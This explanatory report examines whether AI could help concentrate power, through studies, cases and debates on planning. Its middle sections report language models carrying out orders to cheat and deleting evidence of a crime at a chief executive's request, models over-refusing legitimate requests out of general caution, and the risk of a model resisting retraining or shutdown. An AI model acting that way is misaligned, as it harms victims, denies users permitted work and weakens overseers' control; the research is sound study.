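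Qureshi objected that almost everyone would lose from such an outcome and so would resist it. Hadshar replied that people may not notice in time, and that events could move too fast for journalists or judges to follow without AI. She also said she would not worry about extreme concentration of power if AI advanced no further.

The scenario depends heavily on the advisers sharing a bias. If citizens, courts and legislators can ask rival companies' systems the same question and get different answers, they have a reason to look further. The fictional merger matters because it would leave them with fewer rival systems to ask.

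### Dishonest orders to people and to machines

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models follow instructions that people refuse. They asked 390 Americans to write instructions for someone else, who would report the results of ten die rolls. The writers earned more when higher numbers were reported, up to six cents a roll, so some asked for a six every time. The researchers then gave the instructions to language models and to 975 other people, whom they paid to comply. In a second experiment, human and AI agents reported earnings that were taxed at 35%, with the tax going to the Red Cross.

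Human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, while the models carried out about 60% in the tax experiment and 95% in the die-roll experiment. The difference remained when the researchers gave each kind of agent the instructions meant for the other, so it didn't come from how people wrote to machines. Reminding the models that dishonesty is unfair reduced cheating, but three of the four models still usually cheated in the die-roll experiment. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of every request worked best.

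Köbis and colleagues also found that people were more willing to cheat when they could give a machine a vague goal instead of explicit rules. When participants reported their own rolls, 95% were honest. About 75% were honest when they had to write explicit rules for a machine, and only about 15% when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A minister could similarly tell a benefits system to reduce spending and leave it to identify the claimants least likely to appeal.

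The percentages do not carry over to officials. The participants were anonymous, had only cents at stake and would never meet the person giving the order, whereas an official who refuses may lose a career and a soldier may go to prison. In Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience experiment, with the experimenter in the room, 26 of 40 people gave what they believed were the most severe electric shocks available. But officials also swear oaths, can consult lawyers and may be prosecuted for obeying. The experiments are better evidence that the models obeyed readily than that human officials would refuse.

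Even a modest rate of refusal can matter. Suppose an illegal order needs ten officials, and each has a 40% chance of agreeing to carry it out. If the ruler can ask only ten people, the chance that all of them agree is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. But rulers can replace those who refuse, as China's leaders replaced Xu. The ruler would then have to ask 25 people on average, 15 of whom would refuse. Their refusals would slow the order down without stopping it, and any of them might warn a judge or a journalist. If ten copies of the same AI model held the posts, they would probably all react in the same way. The ruler could test one copy in private and keep rewording the order until it worked.

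Newer models differ widely. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) put 16 models in charge of monitoring messages at a fictional bank. The messages indicated that the chief executive had attacked an employee who had found evidence of fraud, and that the employee was bleeding in the basement. The chief executive then told the model to delete everything the employee had sent that day. The models deleted evidence in 105 of 160 runs, and 12 of the 16 did so in at least half of their runs. GPT-5.2, o3 and two Claude models never deleted any, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee every time.

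Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of those models, had complied with 98% of the requests to cheat in the die-roll experiment. It seems to have treated cheating over a few cents differently from a violent crime, which suggests that a model's willingness to cheat in small matters doesn't reliably predict what it would do in a coup. But Rivasseau used only one scenario, set in a company and involving an obvious crime, whereas an order to delay counting postal votes might look like ordinary administration.

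### Facial recognition and unrest in China

China's local governments have used AI for political control since the 2010s. In "AI-tocracy" (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of government contracts with data on unrest. They found that local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology after protests in their area.

The economists used the weather to test whether the technology reduced protest, since people protest more on fine days. Fine weather had less effect on protest in places that had bought more of the technology. Companies with government contracts went on to produce more software, including for private customers, and became more likely to export. A government could thus make its suppliers more innovative by buying a tool to keep itself in power.

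This did not make China's government immune to protest. In November 2022, people in many cities demonstrated against its Covid restrictions, and some held up blank sheets of paper to mock the censors. Surveillance had not prevented the protests, but police traced participants afterwards, reportedly with the help of phone data and facial recognition. The government abandoned most of the restrictions within weeks, under pressure from the protests as well as from economic damage and the spread of the virus.

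In a later paper, the same four economists reported that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import Chinese surveillance AI, especially in years of unrest. The studies cover software that helps human police, so they cannot show what happens when a government no longer needs the police. They do show that officials bought AI for political control as soon as it was useful.

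### DOGE and the American civil service

President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, in January 2025, and Elon Musk informally led it until May. In *AI in Government*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that DOGE used AI more to consolidate power than to help the public. Their main example is a tool for deciding which federal rules to abolish. DOGE intended to use it to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 rules. Meanwhile, the administration dismissed the independent inspectors general who would normally investigate such a programme, and for months it was unclear who ran DOGE or answered for its actions.

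The software could be crude. ProPublica reported in 2025 that a DOGE engineer had built a tool to pick out contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The tool read only the opening pages of each contract and sometimes enormously overstated the contract's value. The engineer said he wouldn't advise anyone simply to follow his code's recommendations. The department said its staff reviewed the results.

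Human officials resisted DOGE. David Lebryk, the most senior career official at the Treasury, opposed giving its staff access to the system that pays the government's bills. His superiors put him on leave, he retired, and DOGE got access. His resistance delayed the decision and brought it to public attention, after which several states sued. If the payments office had been automated, it would have had no official to object.

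DOGE's supporters could cite Weber. If permanent officials can frustrate an elected president, voters have less control over the government, and software that carries out the president's instructions restores some of that control. This is a good argument as long as voters can still remove the president and courts can still enforce the law. It fails when the instructions weaken those checks, as the dismissal of inspectors general did.

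AI was also less important to DOGE than its critics and admirers suggested. DOGE's power came mostly from the president's authority over agencies and from access to their databases and payment systems. Schneier and Sanders themselves say that few of its attempts to automate work succeeded and that it saved little money. DOGE is therefore better evidence of how quickly a government can remove human checks than of what AI can do without them. Schneier and Sanders also think another administration could use the same technology well, for example to speed up decisions on disability benefits, if it disclosed each use and let independent inspectors enforce the rules.

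### Who controls the suppliers?

Few governments could build a leading AI model themselves, and Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* (2026) gives examples of their reliance on private companies. The US defence department has offered several AI companies, including Google and xAI, contracts worth up to $200 million each. Britain has signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. British civil servants also built Consult, a tool that sorts the public's responses to consultations on proposed policies. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, so a private company's model helped determine how the government understood those responses.

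According to Privacy International, British officials call such partnerships "collaborations" rather than procurement. The difference matters because procurement rules usually oblige governments to let competitors bid and to publish what they have bought. A department that relies on a supplier's model may also be unable to tell whether an update has changed the model's advice.

A supplier can have power over a government without planting a secret loyalty, because it can raise prices, withdraw a service or decide what the service may be used for. In 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls, to extend its satellite internet to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, and Musk refused. Whether or not his refusal was wise, Ukraine's elected government could not reverse it.

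Control of the suppliers is itself concentrated. Google's two founders hold a majority of the votes at its parent company through shares with extra voting rights. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The employees could overrule the board because OpenAI could not run without them. If AI did most of a company's research, its staff would lose that power, and whoever held the votes or the passwords would face less resistance.

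Governments also have power over their suppliers, since they can regulate them, cancel their contracts, or in an emergency compel them to cooperate. Buying from several companies would make each easier to replace if officials tested the alternatives and kept their own copies of the data. State ownership would end private control but leave the people who run the state in control. A state-run supplier can also be corrupt, as the prosecution of managers at the agency behind Albania's AI minister suggests.

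### Could AI refuse to help?

If human refusal protects the public, developers could try to reproduce it in machines. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which the company uses to train its Claude models, takes this approach. It explains that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, and asks Claude to think of itself as one of those many hands. Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people are gaining power by fair and open means, and whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account. Helping with an attempt to seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is among the few things Claude must never do, however persuasive the argument for it.

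The constitution also limits how Claude may resist. Claude can decline to take part, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to prevent Anthropic from retraining it or shutting it down. Anthropic reasons that a model's values may be faulty in ways nobody has noticed, and that a model that fought correction would be dangerous. As a result, Claude's refusal lasts only as long as the company's leaders want it to, because they can retrain Claude to obey, which a government cannot do to a general it has jailed for disobedience.

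Such training is also hard to evaluate. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) sent 24 models requests for help with shifting power, in settings from office politics to diplomacy. On average, the models refused 3.1% of requests in which the user would gain power at nobody's expense, 23.6% of those in which the user would take it from someone else, and 41.3% of those in which a whole society would lose power.

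None of these requests mentioned illegal or harmful means, and many ambitions of this kind are legitimate, so a higher refusal rate isn't always better. The models that refused most power grabs also tended to refuse most of the control requests, which shifted no power, so some of their refusals may reflect general caution rather than a defence of democracy. Martorell and colleagues recorded only the first answer to each request, with the models' step-by-step reasoning turned off, whereas someone planning to seize power would presumably try more than once.

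Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors make a related proposal in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, and that governments in particular should not deploy agents that would act as "AI henchmen". Under their proposal, the law would give agents duties but not necessarily rights. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a start-up whose founder uses a team of unsupervised AI agents instead of hiring people. Whatever legal status the agents have, their actions will either comply with the law or break it, so in practice they become subjects of the law.

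An attraction of this proposal is that legislatures and courts would set the standard instead of a company. But courts often decide too late. South Korea's Constitutional Court took four months to rule on Yoon's martial law, while soldiers had to decide whether to obey on the night he declared it. Law-following AI would have had to make the same choice, perhaps while the president's lawyers assured it that the decree was valid. Leaders can also entrench themselves legally. Hungary's governing party won a two-thirds majority in 2010 and used it to write a new constitution, and a law-abiding civil service would have helped it do so. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic tries to cover such cases by asking the model to consider what checks and balances are for, even where the law no longer requires them. This protects better against bad laws, but only by leaving more to the judgement of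 a model that a private company has trained.

### Who would control the refusals?

Whoever deploys a model can influence what it refuses. *AuAu* (2026) reports that, in tests of 17 models, a simple system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model) greatly strengthened authoritarian tendencies, and only two models were robust. A government wouldn't need such a prompt if it could obtain a model without the refusals. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models but not every specialised one. Anyone who can download a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can also train it to refuse less.

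Governments can also put pressure on the company. In early 2026 the US defence department demanded that Anthropic allow it to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The administration then told federal agencies to stop using Claude, Anthropic went to court, and OpenAI made its own agreement with the department. The defence department argued that a supplier should not overrule an elected government on lawful military operations, which is a serious objection to letting companies decide what the state's AI refuses. But the dispute showed that one company's refusal has little effect when the government can buy from another.

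A model's refusals can harm self-government as well as protect it. *Blind Refusal* (2026) concerns models that refuse to help users evade rules even when the rules are unjust or illegitimate. Such a model would be little help to dissidents, and a government could make it even less helpful by passing more rules.

Dividing control would make it harder for any one person to switch off the refusals. Mann (2026), in *Why AI Needs a Separation of Powers*, objects to letting a single algorithm define its own rules, apply them and judge the results. In a government, a legislature could publish the list of orders that official AI systems must refuse, agencies could run the systems, and a court or independent auditor could test them and hear complaints. Changing the list would require the consent of more than one branch. 80,000 Hours says legislators and auditors should have access to the best AI,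 because without it they could not check the people who have it.

Requiring two approvals for every unusual order will slow a government's response to an attack or an epidemic. Separate offices also achieve little if the ministry, the court and the auditor all use the same company's model, because one hidden flaw or loyalty would affect all three.

Hadshar warns that a measure against one group can strengthen another. Government supervision of AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power but gives officials more control over the technology. Similarly, an audit for secret loyalties would remove a hidden mechanism that a well-meaning company might have built to disable its systems if a government used them to seize power, though the public could not tell that company from one with worse intentions.

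People could also keep some jobs that AI would do more cheaply. The obvious ones are certifying elections, carrying out arrests and commanding troops, because a ruler who wants to ignore a court or an election result most needs the cooperation of the people who do them. Those people could still delay an order by refusing it, and would be witnesses to it, but only if they could see what they were approving and had some protection from dismissal. A president with a loyal majority in the legislature could still abolish the jobs, but would have to do so openly and while the people in them could still refuse.

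## The view that AI will be absorbed by existing institutions

Reserving some jobs for people who could refuse an illegal order makes sense only if governments would otherwise give those jobs to machines. Several social scientists and computer scientists doubt that governments will do this soon, or that an automated ministry would obey its leader much better than one staffed by people. They expect AI to change institutions a great deal, but slowly and with confusion and disputes, as railways and electricity did.

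### AI as a social technology

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi set out one version of this view in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They start from Herbert Simon's argument that people can't work out the best solution to most problems, so they settle for one that is good enough and build institutions that simplify the world for them. A baker can learn from a price that flour is scarce without knowing why, and officials can use a census to sort millions of households into a few categories. Farrell and Shalizi call these simplified pictures "coarse-grainings". They describe markets, bureaucracies and democracies as social technologies that use them to coordinate people who will never meet.

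Farrell and Shalizi see a large language model as another such technology, because it compresses what millions of people have written into a form that others can use. They do not see it as an agent with aims of its own. People have often talked about markets and nations as if they had minds, and Farrell and Shalizi think people are now making the same mistake about AI.

Every coarse-graining leaves something out, often to somebody's advantage. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. The grades were so crude that the owners of grain elevators, who bought from farmers, could mix a little good grain into a poor batch and sell all of it as the better grade. Farmers felt they were losing money but struggled to explain how. Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to cause similar disputes that will be even harder to put into words, because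 nobody knows quite what a model has left out. So they don't expect ordinary people to do well by default, even though they reject stories about machines taking over.

### Why replacing officials is harder than it sounds

Some AI enthusiasts see a bureaucracy as a chain of command in which a leader's orders get lost. On this view, AI agents that did exactly as they were told would be a great improvement. Farrell and Shalizi recall that one of them asked a person close to DOGE whether firing many expert officials would endanger national security. The person replied that it wouldn't matter, because AI would match human abilities in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of the jobs anyway.

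Farrell and Shalizi answer that officials, besides passing orders down, have to choose between goals that have no common measure. The Work Projects Administration, an American jobs programme of the 1930s, had to balance stimulating the economy against giving the unemployed immediate help. The city choosing a bus company has to weigh low fares against running a late bus to the outskirts. An AI system can propose a balance, but, as with the choice between inflation and output, no test can show that the balance is right while residents disagree about what they want.

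Unforeseen cases are another difficulty. An official can respond to one by reconsidering what the rule is for, while a statistical model trained to do well on average may put it in the wrong category with high confidence.

AI would not necessarily give rulers the control they want, either. China's central government has judged provincial officials by economic growth, and some responded by manipulating the figures. If the government relied on AI-written reports instead, officials could slant the documents the AI reads. Dictatorships also lack data on the people they most want to find, because repression stops dissidents from acting openly.

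Farrell and Shalizi conclude that AI could make many bureaucratic processes more efficient and might fully automate some. For example, they think language models will be very good at translating between the jargons of different armed services. But they think neither today's AI nor any plausible successor can replace bureaucracy in the way enthusiasts promise. Their "hesitant bet" is that a bureaucracy using AI will be harder to control than its critics fear and its supporters hope.

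This is a strong argument that replacing officials would work badly, but a weaker one that nobody will do it. A mayor who is tired of arguments about fares can let the software decide the trade-off, and it can still produce an answer. The argument gives people a reason to keep such choices, but they still have to act on it. A system that a president can't fully control may also be just as hard for voters to control.

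### The gap between capability and adoption

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the best-known case for expecting slow change. They call AI "normal" because they think people should not see it as something like a separate species. They do not mean that it is minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

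Narayanan restated the argument in a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* He said AI affects the economy in four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, early users experiment, and finally organisations rebuild themselves around the technology. The last stage takes decades. When electricity arrived, factory owners first swapped their steam engines for electric generators and gained little. They took about 40 years to work out that they could send power wherever they needed it, and to rearrange their factories around the assembly line. Narayanan thinks this stage has not really begun for AI, even in software engineering.

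Poor reliability also holds back adoption. An AI agent that scores 70% on a test might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably at any task 30% of the time. An agency could give the first agent the tasks it can do, but could hardly trust the second with any of them. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose dramatically while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. He argues that, for now, an agent can have any two of these properties, but not all three: being general-purpose, working without supervision, and handling high-stakes tasks.

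For a benefits agency, this would mean years of rewriting procedures, retraining staff and deciding who is responsible for mistakes. Courts and legislatures would have time to react. But slow adoption is a weak objection to theorists of gradual disempowerment, who never said that the change would be quick. Narayanan shares some of their concerns, including that people who delegate too much to AI will lose their skills and then control. He also says that a world in which AI owned and ran companies would already be a catastrophe for democratic governance, even if the AI had good values. He disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues mostly about how easily people could prevent it.

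Narayanan thinks that policy and politics can keep people in charge. The usual reply is that whoever holds back will lose out to competitors. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, wrote that an orderly slowdown would probably be good if it were possible, but that without a coordinated global one, developers are pressing on at breakneck speed. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which is one of the competitors, so he is partly describing his own company's choices. Competition is also weaker in much of government than in business. A benefits agency cannot lose its claimants to a rival, so it can keep its officials if taxpayers will pay for them. The argument from competition is much stronger for armies, which do have rivals.

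### What Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in 2026

In *At a glance*, a guide to their essays, Narayanan and Kapoor still present the 2025 essay as the basis of their next book. But in 2026 they were more explicit about its limits. Narayanan said in his keynote that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity makes AI's future effects unlike its past ones, for example if AI systems begin to improve themselves.

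Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May, also explains that slow adoption does not protect anyone from misuse. A criminal can attack a hospital's computers without the reorganisation a firm needs before it can replace its accountants. They recommend building resilience against such attacks, for example by helping hospitals, schools and power companies find and repair their weaknesses.

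They prefer this to "extraordinary" measures, which either restrict companies before anyone has shown harm or rely on emergency powers instead of ordinary lawmaking. Their reason is that a government that had to approve every powerful model might end up controlling what research people could publish, and each new technology would give it grounds for extending that control. They point out that the US government once tried to restrict encryption software, which later became the foundation of online banking.

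Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and that the US federal government is not good at these. This is a problem for the view that existing institutions will absorb AI. Their point about criminals also applies to rulers. A president who wants to use AI against opponents doesn't have to wait for the economy to reorganise, and DOGE gained access to the Treasury's payment system within weeks.

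### Jedlička on the missing resistance

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, raises a different objection. His *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues alongside a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Both scenarios contain a lot of positive feedback, in which a change causes more of the same, as when a rich company buys rules that make it richer. They contain little negative feedback, in which a change provokes something that checks it, as when a rise in temperature makes a thermostat turn off the heating. People hardly fight back in either scenario, which Jedlička finds implausible, and he describes several social processes that could slow, divert or reverse the trend.

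People will respond to what they think AI is doing, just as customers who believe a bank is failing will withdraw their money and cause it to fail, whatever the state of its accounts. Narayanan says that in every case his team examined of layoffs attributed to AI, the company was under financial pressure and found it convenient to blame AI. If workers believe such companies, they may turn against AI for layoffs it didn't cause. People who trust their AI advisers, on the other hand, may see nothing to resist.

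Interpretation matters most when people organise around it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička expects AI to similarly set "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, against "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or autonomy. He notes that many workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may organise more effectively than weavers could.

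The theory of leverage suggests that resistance works when those in power still need the people resisting. In 1812, Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime and the government sent thousands of soldiers, and the machines stayed in use. In 2023, Hollywood's writers stopped work for 148 days, and the studios agreed, among other things, not to make them use AI. The studios gave way because they still needed writers. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated security forces to contain a revolt, and Jedlička does not show that they are wrong.

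Countries will also differ. The European Union has strict rules on AI and a tradition of protecting workers, China's Communist Party controls companies and public debate, and the United States has relied largely on voluntary measures. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be global. If restraint puts countries at a competitive disadvantage, the more cautious ones may have to follow the others, but they could at least see first what had happened elsewhere.

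His remaining mechanisms can push in either direction. Early choices are hard to undo, as when Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled the width of railway tracks, so an early law on AI might last whether it is good or bad. People may also grow attached to AI. In one study he cites, children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. But people who feel that something is taking away their freedom often try to get it back, and some may rebel against an AI that watches over them.

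Jedlička calls the possible result a "social singularity", a sudden change in society caused by the expectation of superhuman AI rather than by its arrival. People who believed superhuman AI was coming might stop the technology, which would make the prediction false. He acknowledges that a failed revolt can strengthen the people it was aimed at, and that society could follow the gradual path for many years before unrest broke out. He does not specify the conditions under which each mechanism would prevail, so he gives reasons to doubt a smooth decline but no estimate of how likely a reversal is.

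### The votes against data centres

In an early test on 3 November 2026, American voters sided against the data-centre industry on almost all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count that Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

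This is the kind of negative feedback that Jedlička finds missing. The industry grew quickly, and its neighbours used an ordinary democratic procedure to obstruct it. They also had leverage that doesn't depend on their work, because an AI company may be able to do without a town's workers but still needs land, electricity and permits.

The votes are weaker evidence about self-government. Opponents complained mainly of utility bills, water use and air pollution, and few of these complaints would apply to software that decides benefit claims. In *Andy Masley on Why Data Centers Aren't the Real AI Problem* (Mounk, 2026), the writer Andy Masley considers the fears about water overblown. If he is right, the votes fit Jedlička's claim that beliefs drive resistance, but the resistance may be aimed at the wrong target. A company that loses a vote can build in another town or country, and the residents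 who defeated it gain no say over how their own government uses AI.

### How much control is there to lose?

In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), Scott Veitch, a legal theorist at the University of Hong Kong, argues that democracies have never held economic power properly to account, so people have less power to lose than warnings about disempowerment suggest. He cites the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who wrote in 1944 that the US Constitution protected private property so strongly that voters were powerless against owners. Large companies lawfully avoid tax on much of their profits. After the financial crisis of 2008, taxpayers paid to rescue the banks, while those who had caused the crisis largely escaped responsibility. Veitch regards such outcomes as the democratic state working normally.

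Veitch thinks that people never had control to lose, but that AI is still a serious threat. He argues that the race to cut labour costs with AI amounts to a bet against the value of human beings, and that autonomous AI agents will be entirely beyond the law because no court can punish them. He compares applying the law to such an agent to reading a criminal statute to a horse.

But the law handles horses quite well by making their owners pay for the damage. It could treat AI agents the same way whenever a court can find the person or company behind them. Veitch's harder case is agents that manage their own money and run on blockchains, which are shared records with no central operator. There may then be nobody to sue and no single machine to switch off.

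Veitch also exaggerates how powerless voters have been. Americans elected the legislators who introduced a federal income tax, limited working hours and protected trade unions, all before Polanyi's book appeared. The objection is still useful, because it discourages comparisons between AI and an ideal democracy. When software takes over decisions, a borrower who never had any say in how a bank lends loses little self-government, while a benefit claimant who can take an official to a tribunal could lose much more.

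### Which arguments depend on what AI can do?

The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) claims in *AI is not a normal technology* that the whole dispute depends on whether AI can do everything a human can do, but better. Some of the sceptics' arguments do depend on this, and a few of those are already out of date. In July 2026 Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" of great scientific discovery. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of computer code to 76,000. The proof also makes it harder to sustain Farrell and Shalizi's claim that models tend to become "hot messes" as they reason for longer. Reliability could improve just as suddenly,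 and an agency might then get an agent with all three of Narayanan's properties.

The argument about trade-offs is much safer from advances in AI. A computer can check a proof line by line, but no improvement in AI will let it check whether a city has struck the right balance between cheap fares and late-night buses. Veitch's point about economic power doesn't depend on AI's abilities either. The argument about the slowness of institutions partly does. AI could draft a new benefits procedure in an afternoon, but a legislature would still have to debate it and a union might still oppose it, unless the government bypassed both.

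People can be willing to resist AI even if it becomes powerful, and may become more willing as it takes more of their work. But the kind of resistance Jedlička expects is more likely to succeed while employers and governments still need the people who are resisting. A studio that could make films without writers, for example, would have had little reason to settle with them.

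## Whether AI makes central control of the economy workable

Markets limit how much of an economy any one organisation can control. A studio that could make films without writers would still have to buy cameras from companies that set their own prices, and sell tickets to people who could watch something else. If AI could replace markets too, a government or a very large company might direct most of what people produce and buy, as Fresco hoped his computers would. Economists began arguing about whether this is possible long before AI, in the socialist calculation debate.

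### Mises, Lange and Hayek

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the debate in 1920. He argued that if the public owns the means of production, there is no market for capital goods such as machines, so planners have no rational basis for pricing them or choosing between their uses (summarised in Dahdah, 1987, *History and Analysis of the Socialist Calculation Debate*).

Suppose a factory can build buses from steel or aluminium. Aluminium buses burn less fuel, but smelting aluminium takes a lot of electricity. Engineers can measure both quantities, but whether the saving is worthwhile depends on what other people could have done with the electricity. A private manufacturer compares prices, which reflect what other buyers are willing to pay. If the state owns every smelter and power station, nobody buys or sells aluminium, and its price is only a number set by an official. Davidson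 (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, quotes Mises's further argument that even the greatest genius could not weigh so many alternatives alone, and that private property divides this mental work among many people.

Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner answered in the 1930s that officials could find the right prices by trial and error. In Lange's scheme, a planning board announces a price for aluminium, and the managers of state factories take it as given when they decide what to use. If aluminium runs short, the board raises the price, and if it piles up, the board lowers it. The board therefore never has to solve the thousands of equations that describe the economy.

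Friedrich Hayek's reply, "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), shifted the argument from calculation to knowledge. Much of what matters in an economy, he wrote, is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". Kiesling, in *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, quotes his examples, such as a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty steamers. A planning board that revised the price of freight once a month would not know about a half-empty ship leaving tomorrow. Prices let people respond to such knowledge without having it themselves. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and its users cut back without needing to know why.

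Some of this knowledge is also tacit, meaning people can use it but can't put it into words. Most cyclists, for example, can't explain how they keep their balance. A board that asked for such knowledge would not get it, even from people who wanted to help.

### Lange's computer and Chile's telex machines

Lange returned to the argument in 1967, in "The Computer and the Market". He said that if he were writing his old essay again, he would answer Hayek, "so what's the trouble?" He argued that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second, without the booms and slumps that markets go through on the way to an answer, and he described the market as a computing device from before the electronic age.

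Lange also made concessions that people who quote him usually leave out. He accepted that some economies might be too complex for any computer, and that planners would have to check their forecasts against actual sales, since shops in socialist countries already sold consumer goods through a market. He expected computers to be most useful for long-term investment, where today's prices are a poor guide because investment changes what people want. His example was television, which nobody wanted until there was a television industry. But none of this answers Hayek's objection, because Lange did not explain how planners would get the numbers to put into the computer.

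In 1971 Salvador Allende's government in Chile, which was nationalising much of the country's industry, hired the British consultant Stafford Beer to design a more modest system, called Cybersyn. State factories sent figures on output, materials and absent workers by telex to a computer in Santiago, where software checked them for unusual changes. A factory with a problem had some time to fix it before the system alerted officials higher up. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, the government used the telex network to find vehicles that were still running and send them where supplies were short. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project before it was complete.

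Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, considers Cybersyn important as a feedback system in which people still made the decisions, not as proof that anyone could run a whole economy from the centre. Cybersyn did not set prices or calculate a national plan. The Soviet computer scientist Victor Glushkov had proposed a much larger network in 1962, but according to the Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*, the authorities refused to pay for it.

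AI has revived the idea of a centrally planned economy. Robson and Tosi, in *AI and Political Economy*, quote the legal scholar Feng Xiang's claim that AI is the first real alternative to market signals. To serve as an alternative, AI would have to compute a plan, obtain the knowledge the plan requires, and give people reasons to reveal what they know and to discover more.

### Computing a plan

The basic calculation is simple. Suppose an economy makes only steel and energy. Each unit of steel takes 0.2 units of energy to make, each unit of energy takes 0.1 units of steel, and people want 100 units of steel and 50 of energy for their own use. The planner has to find

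steel = 100 + 0.1 × energy
energy = 50 + 0.2 × steel

The answer is about 107 units of steel and 71 of energy, because the two industries use up some of each other's output. A real economy has millions of products, but most need only a few direct inputs, which makes the equations much easier to solve. In *Against Hayek*, Cockshott and Cottrell (2007) argue that modern computers can solve them.

In Fernández Salguero's simulation, a computer solved equations of this kind for 2,600 sectors in less than a hundredth of a second. He also compared a planner with two kinds of market in 15 invented economies of 150 sectors each, using a single score for failures such as unmet needs, inequality and corruption. Lower scores were better. The planner averaged between 0.10 and 0.11, and the better of the two markets averaged about 0.27.

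Fernández Salguero warns against reading this as a victory for planning, since the program favoured the planner in several ways. The planner knew exactly which inputs each industry needed and estimated demand to within about 3%. In the market version of a typical simulated economy, about 41% of sectors had no firms, and none could enter to meet demand. The program also set the planner's violations of people's rights to zero. The simulation therefore supports Lange on the speed of calculation, but it gives the planner most of the knowledge that Hayek said no planner could have.

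Planning also requires forecasts. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025) describes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument that AI will struggle to predict systems whose parts influence one another, as people in an economy do. Companies can't predict such systems either, but when one of several companies misjudges next year's demand for buses, the others may have guessed right, whereas a single planner's mistake affects everyone.

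### Obtaining the knowledge

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI is making local knowledge much easier to collect. A shopkeeper might once have known better than any distant executive which customers loved peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's headquarters can now learn this from checkout data. AI can also pick up skills that people can't explain. Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who popularized the idea of tacit knowledge, used driving as an example of such a skill, and self-driving cars now operate in several cities.

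Kiesling and other economists of the Austrian school, which follows Mises and Hayek, reply that some knowledge does not exist until people have to choose. For example, Kiesling would not know how much a can of sparkling water was worth to her if someone asked out of the blue. She finds out when she is at an airport with a free water fountain nearby, or when she has just walked five miles on a hot day. The AI company Thinking Machines similarly argued in July 2026 that gathering knowledge for one central intelligence faces the same difficulty as central planning (quoted in DBx, 2026, on the blog Cafe Hayek).

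The water example is weaker than it looks, because an AI system with enough sales records could predict quite well what thirsty walkers will pay. But those records exist only because people bought water at prices they were free to refuse. A planner that learned from market data and then replaced the markets would stop receiving that data, and its estimates of what people want would go out of date.

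New products are a harder case for the planner. The Cosmos Institute describes how Akio Morita, the co-founder of Sony, launched the Walkman in 1979 although his colleagues objected and the company's surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. People discovered they wanted one after it went on sale. A planner could run experiments too, and AI could make them cheaper, but it would have to keep paying for ideas that it predicted would fail. Markets fund such ideas without anyone deciding that they should, because an inventor whom one investor turns down can ask another.

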